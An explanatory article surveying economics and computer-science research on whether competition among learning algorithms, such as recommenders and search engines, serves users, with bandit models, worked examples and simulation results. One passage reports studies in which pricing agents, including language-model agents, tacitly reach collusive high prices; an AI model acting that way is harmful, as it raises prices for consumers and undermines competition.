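# Does market competition make learning algorithms serve users better?

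## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Search engines, recommendation feeds and chatbots improve by learning from the people who use them. An algorithm that improves from its own users' data is a *learner*, and the firm that runs it and competes for users is a *provider*. In ordinary markets, economists expect competition to push sellers toward what buyers want. Researchers in economics and computer science study whether this holds when the product is a learner. The measure is *user welfare*, meaning how well users fare, which can differ from how many of them pick a provider or how much they like it.

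### The ordinary argument for competition

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic version in 1883. Two firms sell the same good, each unit costs 10 dollars to make, and buyers go to whichever firm is cheaper. If one firm charges 15 dollars, the other can charge 14.99 and take the whole market. The first firm then does better at 14.98, and so on down to 10 dollars. The process stops there because a firm that raises its price loses every buyer and a firm that lowers it loses money on every sale. Economists call this an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

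The same reasoning applies to quality as to price. If two search engines are free and users can see which one gives better results, the worse one loses all its users, so both have to offer the best results they can afford. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) recounts that economists have formalized this argument for firms with identical products, and that the idea underlies both measures of market power and antitrust policy.

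The argument assumes that buyers can tell which offer is better, that the quality one buyer gets does not depend on how many other people buy, and that the rivals compete rather than collude.

This reasoning applies less well to learning algorithms. Quality is hard to judge, because someone who searches for a plumber sees one page of results and rarely finds out what a rival engine would have shown. Quality also depends on how many people use the algorithm. Jagadeesan and colleagues write $R_A(n)$ for the reward a user can expect from algorithm $A$ when $n$ users share it. Unlike a loaf of bread, a learning algorithm can get much better as $n$ grows, so a mediocre algorithm with a million users may serve each of them better than a superior algorithm with a thousand. The provider with more users then has an edge over its rivals even if it doesn't fully cater to anyone.

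Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, describe users as at once customers who bring in revenue, a source of data, and the people who decide which provider wins. A search engine that loses a user therefore loses some of its ability to improve as well as revenue, unlike a bakery, which loses only the sale.

### Learning by trying things on users

Most of the theory models the learner's task as a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which an algorithm has $K$ options and $T$ rounds. In each round it picks one option and observes a reward for that option only. For example, a news site picks a headline for each visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks, but it never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a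 different headline.

An algorithm can get that missing information through *exploration*, which means trying an option that looks worse now to learn whether it is actually better, as when a music service adds an unknown song to a playlist. A *greedy algorithm* never explores on purpose. It always picks the option that looks best on present data, like a feed that shows only videos with a proven record.

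Greedy algorithms can go wrong very early and never recover. Suppose a video service has two thumbnails for the same film, and 60% of viewers would click on the first but only 50% on the second. The service shows each thumbnail once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better thumbnail gets no click and the worse one does. The better thumbnail's average is then zero, while the other's can fall but never reach zero, so the service shows the worse thumbnail forever.

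*Regret* measures the damage: it is the reward lost by not having used the best option from the start. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu(a_t)$ that of the option picked in round $t$, then

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

In the unlucky thumbnail case, the service loses 0.1 clicks per viewer, so the loss grows in proportion to the audience and reaches about 100,000 clicks over a million viewers.

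Exploration changes how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. The crudest method tries each option $N$ times and then sticks with the apparent winner. With two options, the trial rounds add at most about $N$ to regret. The averages are still off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ after these trials, so the remaining rounds can add up to about $T/\sqrt{N}$ more. Choosing $N$ to balance the two terms gives regret of roughly $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adaptive methods drop an option as soon as the data show with high confidence that it is worse, and choosing between nearly tied options adds little regret anyway. Their regret therefore grows more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the crude method.

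These are long-run comparisons, though. Aridor and colleagues stress that an algorithm that is better in the long run may be worse at first, and a provider with rivals has to survive that early period. This is how rivalry can suppress exploration.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a fairly complete account of when greedy algorithms fail outside toy examples. It covers problems where something is known in advance about how the rewards of different options relate to each other. Failure comes from what the paper calls a decoy, which is an alternative set of rewards, consistent with that prior knowledge, under which some inferior option has the same reward as it really does but would be the best choice. An algorithm that keeps choosing this option gets no data that could reveal the mistake. The greedy algorithm has some chance of getting stuck permanently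 whenever a decoy exists, and without one the problem is so easy that almost any sensible algorithm succeeds.

But the chance that a greedy algorithm gets stuck may be very small. And when the algorithm can tailor its choices to each user, sufficiently varied users can do the exploring for it, at least if rewards depend on user traits in a simple enough way. A personalized feed may therefore lose less by being greedy than the simple account suggests.

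### What exploration costs in practice

Exploration does make service worse for users on real platforms. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, 2026) describes this problem at Roblox, a gaming platform that personalizes thumbnails for millions of users. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, draws a plausible score for each option given the data so far and shows the option with the highest draw. By default, it usually assumes that every new item has a 50% chance of success. Far fewer than half are good, so the system keeps showing weak ones. Zhao instead chooses the starting assumption to control how often a new item beats the current winner.

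The benefits of exploration are harder to see than the costs. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports live experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms. Ordinary A/B tests, which compare two randomly chosen groups of users, often show exploration as neutral or harmful. One reason is that both groups draw on the same pool of videos, so the other group also benefits from what the exploring group discovers. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. With exploration, the number of videos that collected more than 100 positive interactions within a week, after their exploration boost had ended, rose by 119%. Over three months, the number passing much higher thresholds, from ten thousand to ten million, rose by about 50%.

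To measure the effect on users, they hid part of the catalog from some people for four weeks and tracked how many satisfied users the platform had each day. They conclude that a larger pool of discoverable videos improves the long-term experience. One experiment showed that exploration enlarges the pool, and the other that a larger pool helps users. Together they seem like reasonable evidence that exploration is worthwhile, though neither tested this directly. A nervous firm might still skip exploration because it worsens the experience of this week's users, and a standard test can miss the benefit entirely.

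### How users choose, and what their choices feed

How much a temporary dip in quality hurts a provider depends on the *choice rule*, meaning how users pick between providers. An earlier paper by three of the same authors as Aridor and colleagues' work, also called *Competing Bandits* (2017), lines up four rules from harsh to lenient:

- Under HardMax, every user takes the provider that looks best, so a search engine that falls slightly behind loses everyone.
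- Under HardMax&Random, a few users choose at random, like people who type into whatever search box their phone came with. Every provider keeps a small share no matter what.
- Under SoftMax, the odds shift smoothly with the difference in quality. One of two music services keeps close to half the market as long as it isn't much worse than the other.
- Under uniform choice, users ignore quality and there is no competition at all.

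*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) uses a version of SoftMax in which a single number, $\alpha$, represents how well informed users are. A provider gets weight $e^{\alpha}$ if its prediction for a given user is right and weight 1 if it is wrong, and the user picks each provider with probability proportional to its weight. With two restaurant recommenders, one right and one wrong, the user picks the right one half the time at $\alpha = 0$, about 88% of the time at $\alpha = 2$, and almost always at $\alpha = 8$.

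Users' choices then affect quality. In a *data feedback loop*, more users provide more data, the data improve the service, and the better service attracts more users. For example, a search engine that handles more queries records more clicks and can rank results better. The loop also works in reverse. A provider that explores may look worse for a while, lose users, and then have less data to recover with. Aridor and colleagues call the extreme case a "death spiral".

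Feedback also means an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If everyone uses one search engine, one person who switches to a rival with no users may get worse results. Staying can then be an equilibrium even if everyone would be better off switching together.

### Three measures that are easy to mix up

Whether competition makes a learner "better" can depend on how "better" is measured. Ginart and colleagues distinguish between a provider's market share (how many queries it wins), the accuracy users get from the provider they chose, and a provider's accuracy for the whole population, including people who chose other providers.

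An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Half of all listeners like jazz and half like metal. The only music service picks a song the listener enjoys 80% of the time for both groups. Two services then replace it. One is right 90% of the time for jazz fans and 50% for metal fans, and the other is the reverse.

| Market | Share of each service | Quality users get | Each service's quality for the whole population |
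|---|---|---|---|
| One general service | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Two services, users pick the one that suits them | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Two services, users pick at random | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Replacing a single service with two well-chosen ones helps every listener, but each of the two is worse for the population as a whole than the single service was. Market share doesn't distinguish the second row from the third. Learning algorithms may specialize in this way without anyone planning it, simply by learning from the users who chose them.

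These measures also all differ somewhat from user welfare. In simple models, the reward an algorithm receives is the user's benefit. In practice, the reward is often a click or a rating, and people can click on things that don't benefit them.

### Prices, and why quality is the main issue

Research on pricing software has focused most on the assumption that rivals compete at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in simulated markets. Without communicating, pairs of programs ended up with 70 to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring, and they kept prices high by answering a price cut with a temporary price war. This took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, so it was easy to doubt that the result mattered in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and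 Shorrer (2024) weaken that objection in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which found that pricing agents built on language models reach high prices quickly without any instruction to collude. A 2026 revision finds the same with GPT-5.2. However, in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report that most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price when the goods are identical. In their experiments, language-model agents that set a price every round from the raw history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only occasionally, from summaries of past results, moved toward the competitive level when they faced each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites field evidence from a study of German gas stations, in which margins rose after both stations in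 a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Price plays a smaller role for search engines and recommendation feeds. As Aridor and colleagues point out, ads or cheap subscriptions fund many online platforms, so these platforms compete mainly on quality. Providers could conceivably collude on quality too, but most models of learners under competition assume that providers want as many users as they can get, and researchers use them to study whether those users end up well served.

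## Two firms that must experiment on their own customers

Suppose a recommendation service has one option that satisfies 60% of its users, and it could try a new one. With probability 0.3, the new option is a hit that satisfies 90% of users. Otherwise it satisfies only 30%, so on average it would satisfy 48%. For simplicity, assume that a single trial reveals whether the new option is a hit.

The trial benefits users as a group. The person who gets the new option is 0.12 worse off on average (0.48 instead of 0.60). Everyone afterwards gets the new option if it is a hit and the old one if it isn't, which averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. Each later user therefore gains 0.09 on average, so the gains of two later users outweigh the first user's loss.

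Now a rival enters that offers the old option and never experiments. A user who knows what both firms are doing and wants the better service today picks the rival, which offers 0.60 against the experimenting firm's 0.48. Every later user faces the same choice, because the experimenting firm still has had no one to experiment on. It therefore never runs the one trial after which it could offer everyone 0.69.

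### The general model

Mansour, Slivkins and Wu built a general model of this problem, and Aridor and colleagues extended it. Two firms face the same multi-armed bandit. Users arrive one by one, and each picks a firm. The firm picks an option, and only that firm learns whether the user is satisfied. Its rival doesn't know that the visit took place. Each firm commits to a learning algorithm before the first user arrives, and each wants as many users as possible.

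In the version of the model that the theorems cover, users know which algorithm each firm runs, how good the options are likely to be, and how many people came before them, but not how those people fared. They use this information to calculate the reward they can expect from each firm, then choose between the firms by applying the choice rule to the difference in expected rewards.

### When every user takes the better offer

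Under HardMax, where everyone takes the better offer, the result in the example holds in general. Suppose one firm is greedy, and the other behaves identically until its $n$-th user, on whom it experiments. Then everyone from the $n$-th arrival onward picks the greedy firm. Being greedy is therefore at least as good for a firm as any other strategy, whatever its rival does, and in the only equilibrium both firms are greedy. In the example, all users get 0.60 forever when they could have had 0.69.

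The proof has two steps. The first is that a firm that departs from the greedy choice makes a strictly worse offer at that moment. The second is what Aridor and colleagues call the "sudden-death" property. Once one user strictly prefers the greedy firm, that firm gains a data point, and more data can't lower its expected offer. The other firm gains no data, so its offer doesn't change. The next user therefore has at least as much reason to pick the greedy firm, and so does every user after that.

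Even a tiny chance of being experimented on is enough to drive users away. Suppose the experimenting firm in the example waits until its third user. The first two people see identical offers and choose by coin toss. The third knows there is a one-in-four chance that both went to the experimenting firm, which would make them the test subject. That firm's expected offer is therefore 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.57, below the other firm's 0.60, and it gets no more users. If it waits until its hundredth user instead, the gap between the offers in round 100 is about 2 × 10⁻³¹, and the result is the same. No real person responds to a gap that small, so the theorem is best read as a limiting case.

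HardMax is just as sensitive to how users break ties. If users always pick firm 1 when the offers look equal, firm 1 can get every user with an algorithm that chooses the most promising option at the start and never changes it. Even a slight bias toward firm 1 is usually enough for it to win all but the first few users, as long as it is greedy in the early rounds. If users behaved this way, a search engine could keep the whole market just by being the default, without learning anything.

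### When some users don't compare

The result changes a lot once a few users choose at random. Suppose 10% of them do, so that each firm gets at least 5% of arrivals. The experimenting firm in the example now gets its one trial sooner or later. Users can't see whether this has happened, but they can work out the odds. The chance that the firm has served nobody before the $t$-th user arrives is $0.95^{t-1}$, so its expected offer is

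$$0.69 - 0.21 \times 0.95^{t-1}.$$

This passes 0.60 at the 18th user. From then on, everyone who compares picks the experimenting firm, and the greedy firm keeps only its 5%.

Aridor and colleagues prove a general version. They rate an algorithm by its expected shortfall $B(n)$, the gap between the best option's reward and the reward that the firm gives its $n$-th user. For greedy algorithms the shortfall often levels off at a constant. It falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ for algorithms that explore on a fixed schedule, and as $n^{-1/2}$ for adaptive ones such as Thompson sampling. If each firm gets at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of arrivals no matter what, firm 1 is sure to win once

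$$B_1(\epsilon n/2) < \tfrac{1}{2} B_2(n)$$

holds for every $n$ beyond some point, given some mild technical conditions. In words, firm 1's shortfall has to be less than half its rival's even when firm 1 has served only a sliver of the users. It then gets $1-\epsilon$ of all further arrivals, the most that the choice rule allows.

This can take a long time. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and all constants set to 1, an adaptive algorithm meets the condition after 16,000 users if its rival is greedy and stuck at a shortfall of 0.1. Against a rival that explores on a fixed schedule, it needs about 4 million users. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the better algorithm may well win sooner. Even so, winning could take longer than an unpopular firm can stay in business.

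An algorithm that explores can also lose to a greedier copy of itself. The copy makes the greedy choice for a random fraction $p$ of its users and runs the original algorithm on the rest. This makes its offer slightly better when the original starts to explore, so it attracts everyone who compares the two. The copy learns nothing from users who get the greedy choice, but with 95% of the market it can still learn faster than the original does with 5%. If the original's market share is $\epsilon$, the copy wins whenever $(1-\epsilon)(1-p) > \epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, it could make the greedy choice for about 94% of its users.

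An even greedier copy can then beat that copy, and so on toward a purely greedy algorithm, which a good exploring algorithm beats in the long run. If firms can choose from every algorithm whose expected reward never falls with more data, there is usually no equilibrium in which each settles on a single algorithm. But if they pick from a short menu and one algorithm is much better than the rest, both firms adopt it. Aridor and colleagues consider this case fairly realistic, since firms choose between types of algorithm more than between small variations. But an exploration rate is easy to turn down, so the drift toward greedier algorithms probably matters in practice.

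Under SoftMax, where a user's odds of choosing a firm shift smoothly with quality, the better algorithm needs a much smaller edge to win. As both firms learn, their offers get closer and users split almost evenly, so both firms have enough data for the better algorithm to show its advantage. But the reward for winning is also small. The better firm's chance of getting each user is only guaranteed to exceed one half by an amount proportional to its rival's remaining shortfall, which shrinks if the rival is learning too.

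### Too little rivalry and too much

Economists have argued since Joseph Schumpeter's work in 1942 that innovation follows an upside-down U, low when competition is very weak or very strong and higher in between. The theorems give the same shape if innovation means adopting a better learning algorithm. Firms have no reason to adopt one when users choose at random, good reason under SoftMax, somewhat less reason when most users compare strictly and a few choose at random, and none under HardMax.

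The cause, though, differs from the one in most of the economic literature, where better technology always helps a firm against its rivals and the only question is whether it is worth the research cost. Here a better algorithm can hurt the firm even if it is free, because exploring makes its current offer worse.

The same shape appears if only the share of users who choose a firm at random varies, with the gain from switching from a greedy algorithm to a better one largest somewhere in the middle. If no users choose at random, a firm that switches can lose users. If very few do, the better algorithm takes so long to catch up that the firm gains little. If almost all do, quality hardly affects market share.

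The argument for the low-competition end is weaker. A firm that cares only about its number of users gains nothing from a better algorithm when those users would come anyway, so even a small deployment cost would deter it. But as Aridor and colleagues note, a monopolist whose interests match those of its users would pick the best algorithm available. It would then serve them better than two competing firms would, because it would learn from the whole market instead of half. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a monopolist earns more when its users are happier.

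### What happened in simulations

The theorems assume that users know the algorithms but see no results. In *The Perils of Exploration under Competition*, Aridor, Liu and colleagues (2019) instead simulated users who know nothing about the algorithms but see a reputation score for each firm, the average satisfaction of its last 100 users. Each user picks the firm with the higher score. The theorems don't apply to this setting, so the simulations are separate evidence rather than a test of the theory.

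Each firm had 10 options and ran one of three algorithms: a greedy one, one that picks an option at random 5% of the time and is otherwise greedy, or Thompson sampling. The contest lasted for 2,000 users. Before it began, each firm had a "warm start", a number of users whom it served without competition. The researchers used three kinds of bandit problem:

- In Needle-in-Haystack, one option satisfies 70% of users and the other nine satisfy 50%.
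- In Uniform, each option's success rate is a random number between 25% and 75%.
- In Heavy-Tail, success rates can fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and very good and very bad options are common.

They drew 1,000 sets of options for each kind and used the same sets and random outcomes in every experiment, so that any differences came from the algorithms. Without competition, Thompson sampling did best in the long run and the greedy algorithm did worst. The table shows Thompson sampling's market share when its rival was greedy, with a margin of error of 2 or 3 points.

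| Problem | Warm start of 20 users | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-Tail | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Uniform | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Needle-in-Haystack | 68% | 62% | 65% |

In Heavy-Tail, an algorithm that explores has to test some terrible options. It loses after a warm start of 20 users, because it is still testing those options when people begin to compare scores, but it wins easily after a warm start of 250, when it has mostly finished. Needle-in-Haystack has no terrible options, so exploring does little harm. Thompson sampling finds the best option sooner there, and competition favors it without any help. The simulations therefore show competition favoring greedy algorithms only when early mistakes do serious harm and firms have little time to make them before people compare scores.

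The market shares don't show how lopsided each contest was. In at least half of the Heavy-Tail runs with the short warm start, all 2,000 users picked the same firm. In this death spiral, the losing firm's score stays the same, so the firm can recover only if the leader's score drops below its own. A 31% share therefore means roughly a 31% chance of winning the whole market.

This winner-take-all contest can also favor the worse algorithm. In Heavy-Tail, the greedy algorithm won 63% of the market against the one that explores 5% of the time, and it still won 56% after a warm start of 500, although its average performance was worse. Results from Needle-in-Haystack suggest why. A greedy algorithm there either finds the best option and sticks with it, which makes it slightly better than Thompson sampling, or gets stuck on a bad one and does much worse. Users who compare two scores respond only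 to which is higher, so an algorithm that is often slightly ahead and sometimes far behind can win most contests while giving users less in total.

Users who choose at random also helped Thompson sampling in the simulations, but slowly. In Heavy-Tail, with 10% of users choosing at random and a 20-user warm start, its share against the greedy algorithm was 43% after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000. Without such users, it stayed at about 30%. In Uniform, its share was only 54% after 10,000 users.

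### The advantage of starting first

If one firm enters the market early, it can explore while its users have nowhere else to go. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm a head start of 200 users. In Heavy-Tail, Thompson sampling was then the early firm's best choice whatever the newcomer did. The newcomer's best reply was a greedy algorithm, which won it 12% of the users who arrived after it entered, compared with 0.3% if it also used Thompson sampling. When both firms used Thompson sampling, the newcomer did better in the other problems, with 12% in Uniform and 17% in Needle-in-Haystack.

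A head start gives a firm both data and reputation. To separate their effects, the researchers reran the contest twice, once deleting the data the early firm had collected while it was alone in the market and once deleting the reputation it had built during that time. When the early firm used Thompson sampling in Heavy-Tail, a greedy newcomer got 34% of users if the early firm kept only its reputation and 15% if it kept only its data. When the early firm was greedy, the newcomer got 33% in both cases. Early data therefore help a firm more if it explores well, because it collects more useful data from the same number of users.

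In the simulations, the data feedback loop amplifies a small lead until it determines which firm wins the market. Some earlier studies had argued that extra data pose little threat to competition because they bring diminishing returns, but those studies looked at one learner at a time. Web search offers evidence on whether the feedback loop has this effect in practice.

Users did best when one firm started first. They fared almost as well as if a single firm running Thompson sampling had served everyone, and clearly better than when two greedy firms started together. Monopoly was about as bad as a simultaneous start, but only because Aridor and colleagues assumed that a monopolist would use the greedy algorithm, which is easier to deploy. The simulations therefore show that users gain when some firm can explore without losing them, but not that a temporary monopoly is better than a well-run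 permanent one.

Adding more greedy firms didn't raise welfare either. Welfare stayed flat or fell slightly, perhaps because each firm had fewer users to learn from. This is surprising because several firms are unlikely to all get stuck on bad options, and users can leave the ones that do. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different simulated market, where going from 4 to 32 platforms barely changed users' gain when the added platforms were weaker than the best existing one.

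### Prices, secrecy and fixed algorithms

The model leaves out prices, which would let a firm pay people to put up with its experiments. In the opening example, a discount worth slightly more than 0.12 would attract the first user. If the rival's price stayed the same, the firm could then charge later users 0.09 more on average, and two of them would cover the discount. Aridor and colleagues suggest that this might prevent death spirals, but leave the question open.

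In *Experimentation in Markets*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2000) model a new product of unknown quality entering a market where firms compete on price and everyone can see how well the product performs. They find the opposite problem. A single market produces too much experimentation, because of how sellers set prices and because buyers learn from each other's purchases. An earlier version of the paper adds that the excess disappears as the product enters more and more separate markets.

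The comparison is imperfect because the new firm in that model sells one fixed product and can influence only how many people try it, whereas a recommendation service chooses which options to test. Still, competition seems to discourage experiments mainly when firms can't compensate the people they experiment on. That describes a free search engine fairly well, since its price is already zero and it could go lower only by paying people to search.

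In the theorems, users avoid a firm that explores because they know it explores. Aridor and colleagues point out that the results also hold when users are mistaken, but then depend on what users believe the firms are doing. If everyone wrongly thinks that both firms are greedy, users split evenly, and a firm that quietly experiments loses no users. Real users rarely know when they are part of an experiment. They can notice worse results, as users do in the simulations, but a test on a small share of visits may not lower a firm's reputation noticeably. The HardMax theorem therefore probably overstates the penalty for small experiments.

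Firms in the model also can't change their algorithms once competition begins. Aridor and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that exploration systems are hard to build, rivals keep theirs private, and a firm's market share can change for reasons unrelated to exploration. This reasonably describes how engineers design the algorithms, but managers can still adjust the amount of exploration by hand in response to market share. A firm with a large lead might explore more, much like the early firm in the simulations, and a firm with a close rival might stop exploring. We can't tell from the model whether users would end up better or worse off.

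### When the experiment pays back the same person

Each user in the model arrives once and leaves, so all the benefit of putting up with a bad recommendation goes to people who come later. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu argue that users in practice rarely think about their effect on an algorithm, since one person's influence is small. This is plausible for a search engine that learns from millions of people, but less so for a video feed that learns what one person likes.

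*How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) studies the second situation. A single user divides her time between two platforms and can switch at any moment. Each platform can show her mainstream content, which she likes with probability $c$, or one of two types of niche content. She likes one niche type with probability $\alpha$, which is higher than $c$, and the other with probability $1-\alpha$. Neither she nor the platforms know at first which niche type suits her, and a platform can find out only by showing her niche content.

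A platform that cares only about the next recommendation shows niche content when it is confident enough that it has the right type. If $\alpha = 0.8$ and $c = 0.7$, it needs to be at least 83% confident. A platform that plans ahead keeps trying at lower confidence, because it may learn something. Its cutoff is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{(c-1+\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{(2\alpha-1)(\gamma-1)+2(\alpha-c)}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{1+\frac{8r\alpha(1-\alpha)}{(2\alpha-1)^2}},$$

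where $r$ is the discount rate, a measure of impatience. For a monopolist with $r = 0.6$, the cutoff is 58%.

With two platforms, a platform's own patience no longer matters. If it experiments for longer than the user wants, she goes to its rival for mainstream content, and it loses both her attention and the chance to learn. In equilibrium, each platform therefore uses the user's discount rate in the formula. For an impatient user with $r = 10$, the cutoff is 78%. The platforms still experiment a little, exactly as much as she would choose herself.

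This is why Cao and colleagues find that algorithms that plan ahead always benefit users under competition but can harm them under monopoly. The user in this example would like the platform to stop at 78%, so she may prefer a short-sighted monopolist that stops at 83% to a patient one that persists down to 58%. Competition protects her from excessive experimentation, which doesn't arise in the competing-bandits model, where the problem is too little experimentation.

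The two models do agree at one extreme. As users become completely impatient, the best algorithm under competition turns into the short-sighted one, and neither platform deliberately explores any more. Users who never come back, as in the competing-bandits model, are somewhat like users who care only about today.

Platforms might still fail to build the better algorithm. Cao and colleagues simulated a market where each platform first decides whether to pay for an algorithm that plans ahead. With a fairly patient user ($r = 1$), each platform earns 2.99 if neither pays and 3.57, before costs, if both do. If only one pays, it earns 5.87 before costs and its rival earns 0.97. Any cost between about 0.58 and 2.60 therefore leads both to invest, which benefits the user but leaves both platforms with less than if neither had invested. When the user is extremely impatient ($r = 1{,}000$), a platform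 that plans ahead takes much less from its rival, and both invest only if the cost is below about 0.77. Users benefit only if a platform builds the algorithm, and that is less likely when platforms compete for impatient users.

The main limitation is that Cao and colleagues model platforms that learn about only one person. The competing-bandits model covers only learning across users, and real services do both. When a music app plays a listener some jazz to find out whether she likes it, she benefits later if she stays. When it plays her an unknown song to find out whether the song is any good, other listeners get most of the benefit. Together, the two models suggest that competing firms can still test a person's taste if she is patient enough, but that competition discourages them from testing new material unless they can hide the drop in quality or make up for it.

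## Two platforms whose users plan ahead, with separate or pooled data

Jagadeesan and colleagues study what competition does when many users share what a platform learns. Like the user in Cao and colleagues' model, these users plan ahead.

### The model

Two platforms face the same multi-armed bandit, and each commits to a learning algorithm. Then $N$ users each pick a platform and stay with it for the whole period. In every round, each user gets one recommendation, and the platforms see how satisfied users were only after all of them have received one. Each user wants the highest total reward, possibly discounted over time. Each platform wants as many users as possible.

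As before, $R_A(n)$ is a user's expected reward when $n$ users share algorithm $A$, here totaled over the whole period. In an equilibrium, no user would gain by picking the other platform. The *user quality level* is the lowest total reward that any user gets in any equilibrium. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare it with two benchmarks. The one-user optimum, $\max_A R_A(1)$, is the highest reward a platform could give a user if it learned from that user alone. The $N$-user optimum, $\max_A R_A(N)$, is the highest reward it could give each user if it learned from all $N$ users.

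The recommendation service from the previous section can illustrate this, although the example isn't Jagadeesan and colleagues' own construction. The old option gives users 0.60 per visit on average. The new one gives 0.48 on its first trial, after which the platform can offer 0.69. Suppose that every user makes three visits:

- If nobody ever tries the new option, a user gets 3 × 0.60 = 1.80.
- A user who tries it on the first visit gets 0.48 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.86.
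- A user who lets someone else try it in the first round gets 0.60 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.98.

Suppose also that a platform's only decision is the probability $q$ with which it tests the new option on each user's first visit. Then

$$R_q(n) = 1.80 - 0.12q + 0.18\left[1-(1-q)^n\right].$$

The second term is a user's expected loss from being tested. The third is the gain on the last two visits, multiplied by the chance that the platform has tested at least one of its $n$ users. With one user, the best choice is to test for certain, which gives 1.86. With 100 users, the best choice is to test each with a probability of about 5%, which gives 1.97.

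### One user

When there is only one user, competition gives them the best possible outcome. If both platforms offer less than 1.86, either can win the user by offering 1.86, so in equilibrium at least one does, and the user picks it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for any bandit problem and any set of algorithms that includes a best one for a single user. Two platforms are enough, just as two firms are in Bertrand's model of price competition. The result also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that two platforms experiment exactly as much as their one user would choose.

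### Many users and separate data

Suppose there are 100 users and each platform learns only from its own users' data. All 100 are on a platform that tests each of them with a probability of 0.5%. It has a 61% chance of testing nobody, and its users get 1.87 each when they could get 1.97. A rival enters and tests each user with the ideal probability of 5%. If all 100 moved, they would get 1.97 each, but a person who moves alone gets only 1.80 because the rival has nobody else to learn from. Even a rival designed for a lone user can offer only 1.86, which is less than the 1.87 from staying, so nobody leaves.

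But the large platform can't serve its users arbitrarily badly. If it tested with probability 0.1%, its users would get 1.82, and a rival that tested everyone would attract them all.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in general, every user quality level from the one-user optimum to the $N$-user optimum can arise in some equilibrium, and no level outside that range can. The proof assumes that extra data never make an algorithm worse for users, and that the platforms can choose from enough algorithms to produce every level in the range.

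The main step is to show that all users end up on the same platform. Suppose they split, with $N_1$ on platform 1 and $N_2$ on platform 2, and nobody wants to move. Then $R_1(N_1) \ge R_2(N_2+1)$ and $R_2(N_2) \ge R_1(N_1+1)$. But if an additional user makes both services better, $R_2(N_2+1) > R_2(N_2)$ and $R_1(N_1+1) > R_1(N_1)$, and the four inequalities contradict each other. So all users are on one platform, and they stay as long as its $R(N)$ is at least the best $R(1)$ its rival could offer.

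This result depends on users being unable to coordinate. In the model, a platform judges an algorithm by the fewest users the algorithm might attract in any equilibrium, so it sees no gain in offering a better one if everyone might stay with its rival anyway. If users could move as a group, they would go wherever $R(N)$ was highest, and only the $N$-user optimum would remain an equilibrium outcome.

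How much users lose in the worst equilibrium depends on how much they need each other's data. If regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, a person who makes 10,000 visits to a platform with no other users loses about 100 rewards, ignoring constants. If 100 such people share a platform, they lose about 1,000 rewards over a million visits, or 10 each. In the worst equilibrium, each person therefore loses about 90 more rewards over 10,000 visits, which is less than 1%. But this assumes there are only a few options. With 10,000 options, a platform learning from one person's 10,000 visits could try each option only once. For a search engine, the one-user optimum is a very weak guarantee, because it means results only as good as an engine could give after learning from your searches alone, plus whatever outside data it has.

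The model doesn't determine which equilibrium a market reaches, but Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that the order of entry can lead to the worst one. The first platform gets every user, and a later rival can win them only if its $R(1)$ beats the first platform's $R(N)$. The first platform can therefore offer as little as the one-user optimum, or less if it has already collected data. In Aridor and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, users did best when one firm started early, and that firm explored well because doing so won it more of the users who arrived later. Here, a platform that already has every user neither gains nor loses by improving. It might still do better to protect its reputation, or worse to earn more from advertising.

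Even the lower limit fails if users choose at random. Suppose both platforms test with a probability of 0.5% and every user picks one by tossing a coin. Nobody has a reason to do otherwise, since the platforms are identical, but each platform learns from only about half the users. Users get about 1.84, less than the 1.86 that a platform could give its only user.

### Pooled data and free-riding

If the platforms pool their data, both learn from all 100 users, and the larger one loses its advantage. Policy reports have proposed shared access to data for this reason, but in the model, pooling creates a different problem.

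Suppose both platforms test with the ideal probability of 5%, so everyone gets 1.973. If one stops testing, a user who moves there gets 1.979, because the other 99 users still face the tests and she benefits from the results. Everyone else has the same reason to move, so 5% can't be an equilibrium.

In equilibrium, users are indifferent between being tested and not being tested. A tested user gets 1.86 whatever happens to others. An untested user gets $1.80 + 0.18P$, where $P$ is the chance that the platforms test someone else. These payoffs are equal when $P$ is one third. Each platform then tests each user with a probability of about 0.4%, and there is only a 34% chance that anyone tries the new option. Each user gets 1.86 on average, the same as they would get with no other users to learn from.

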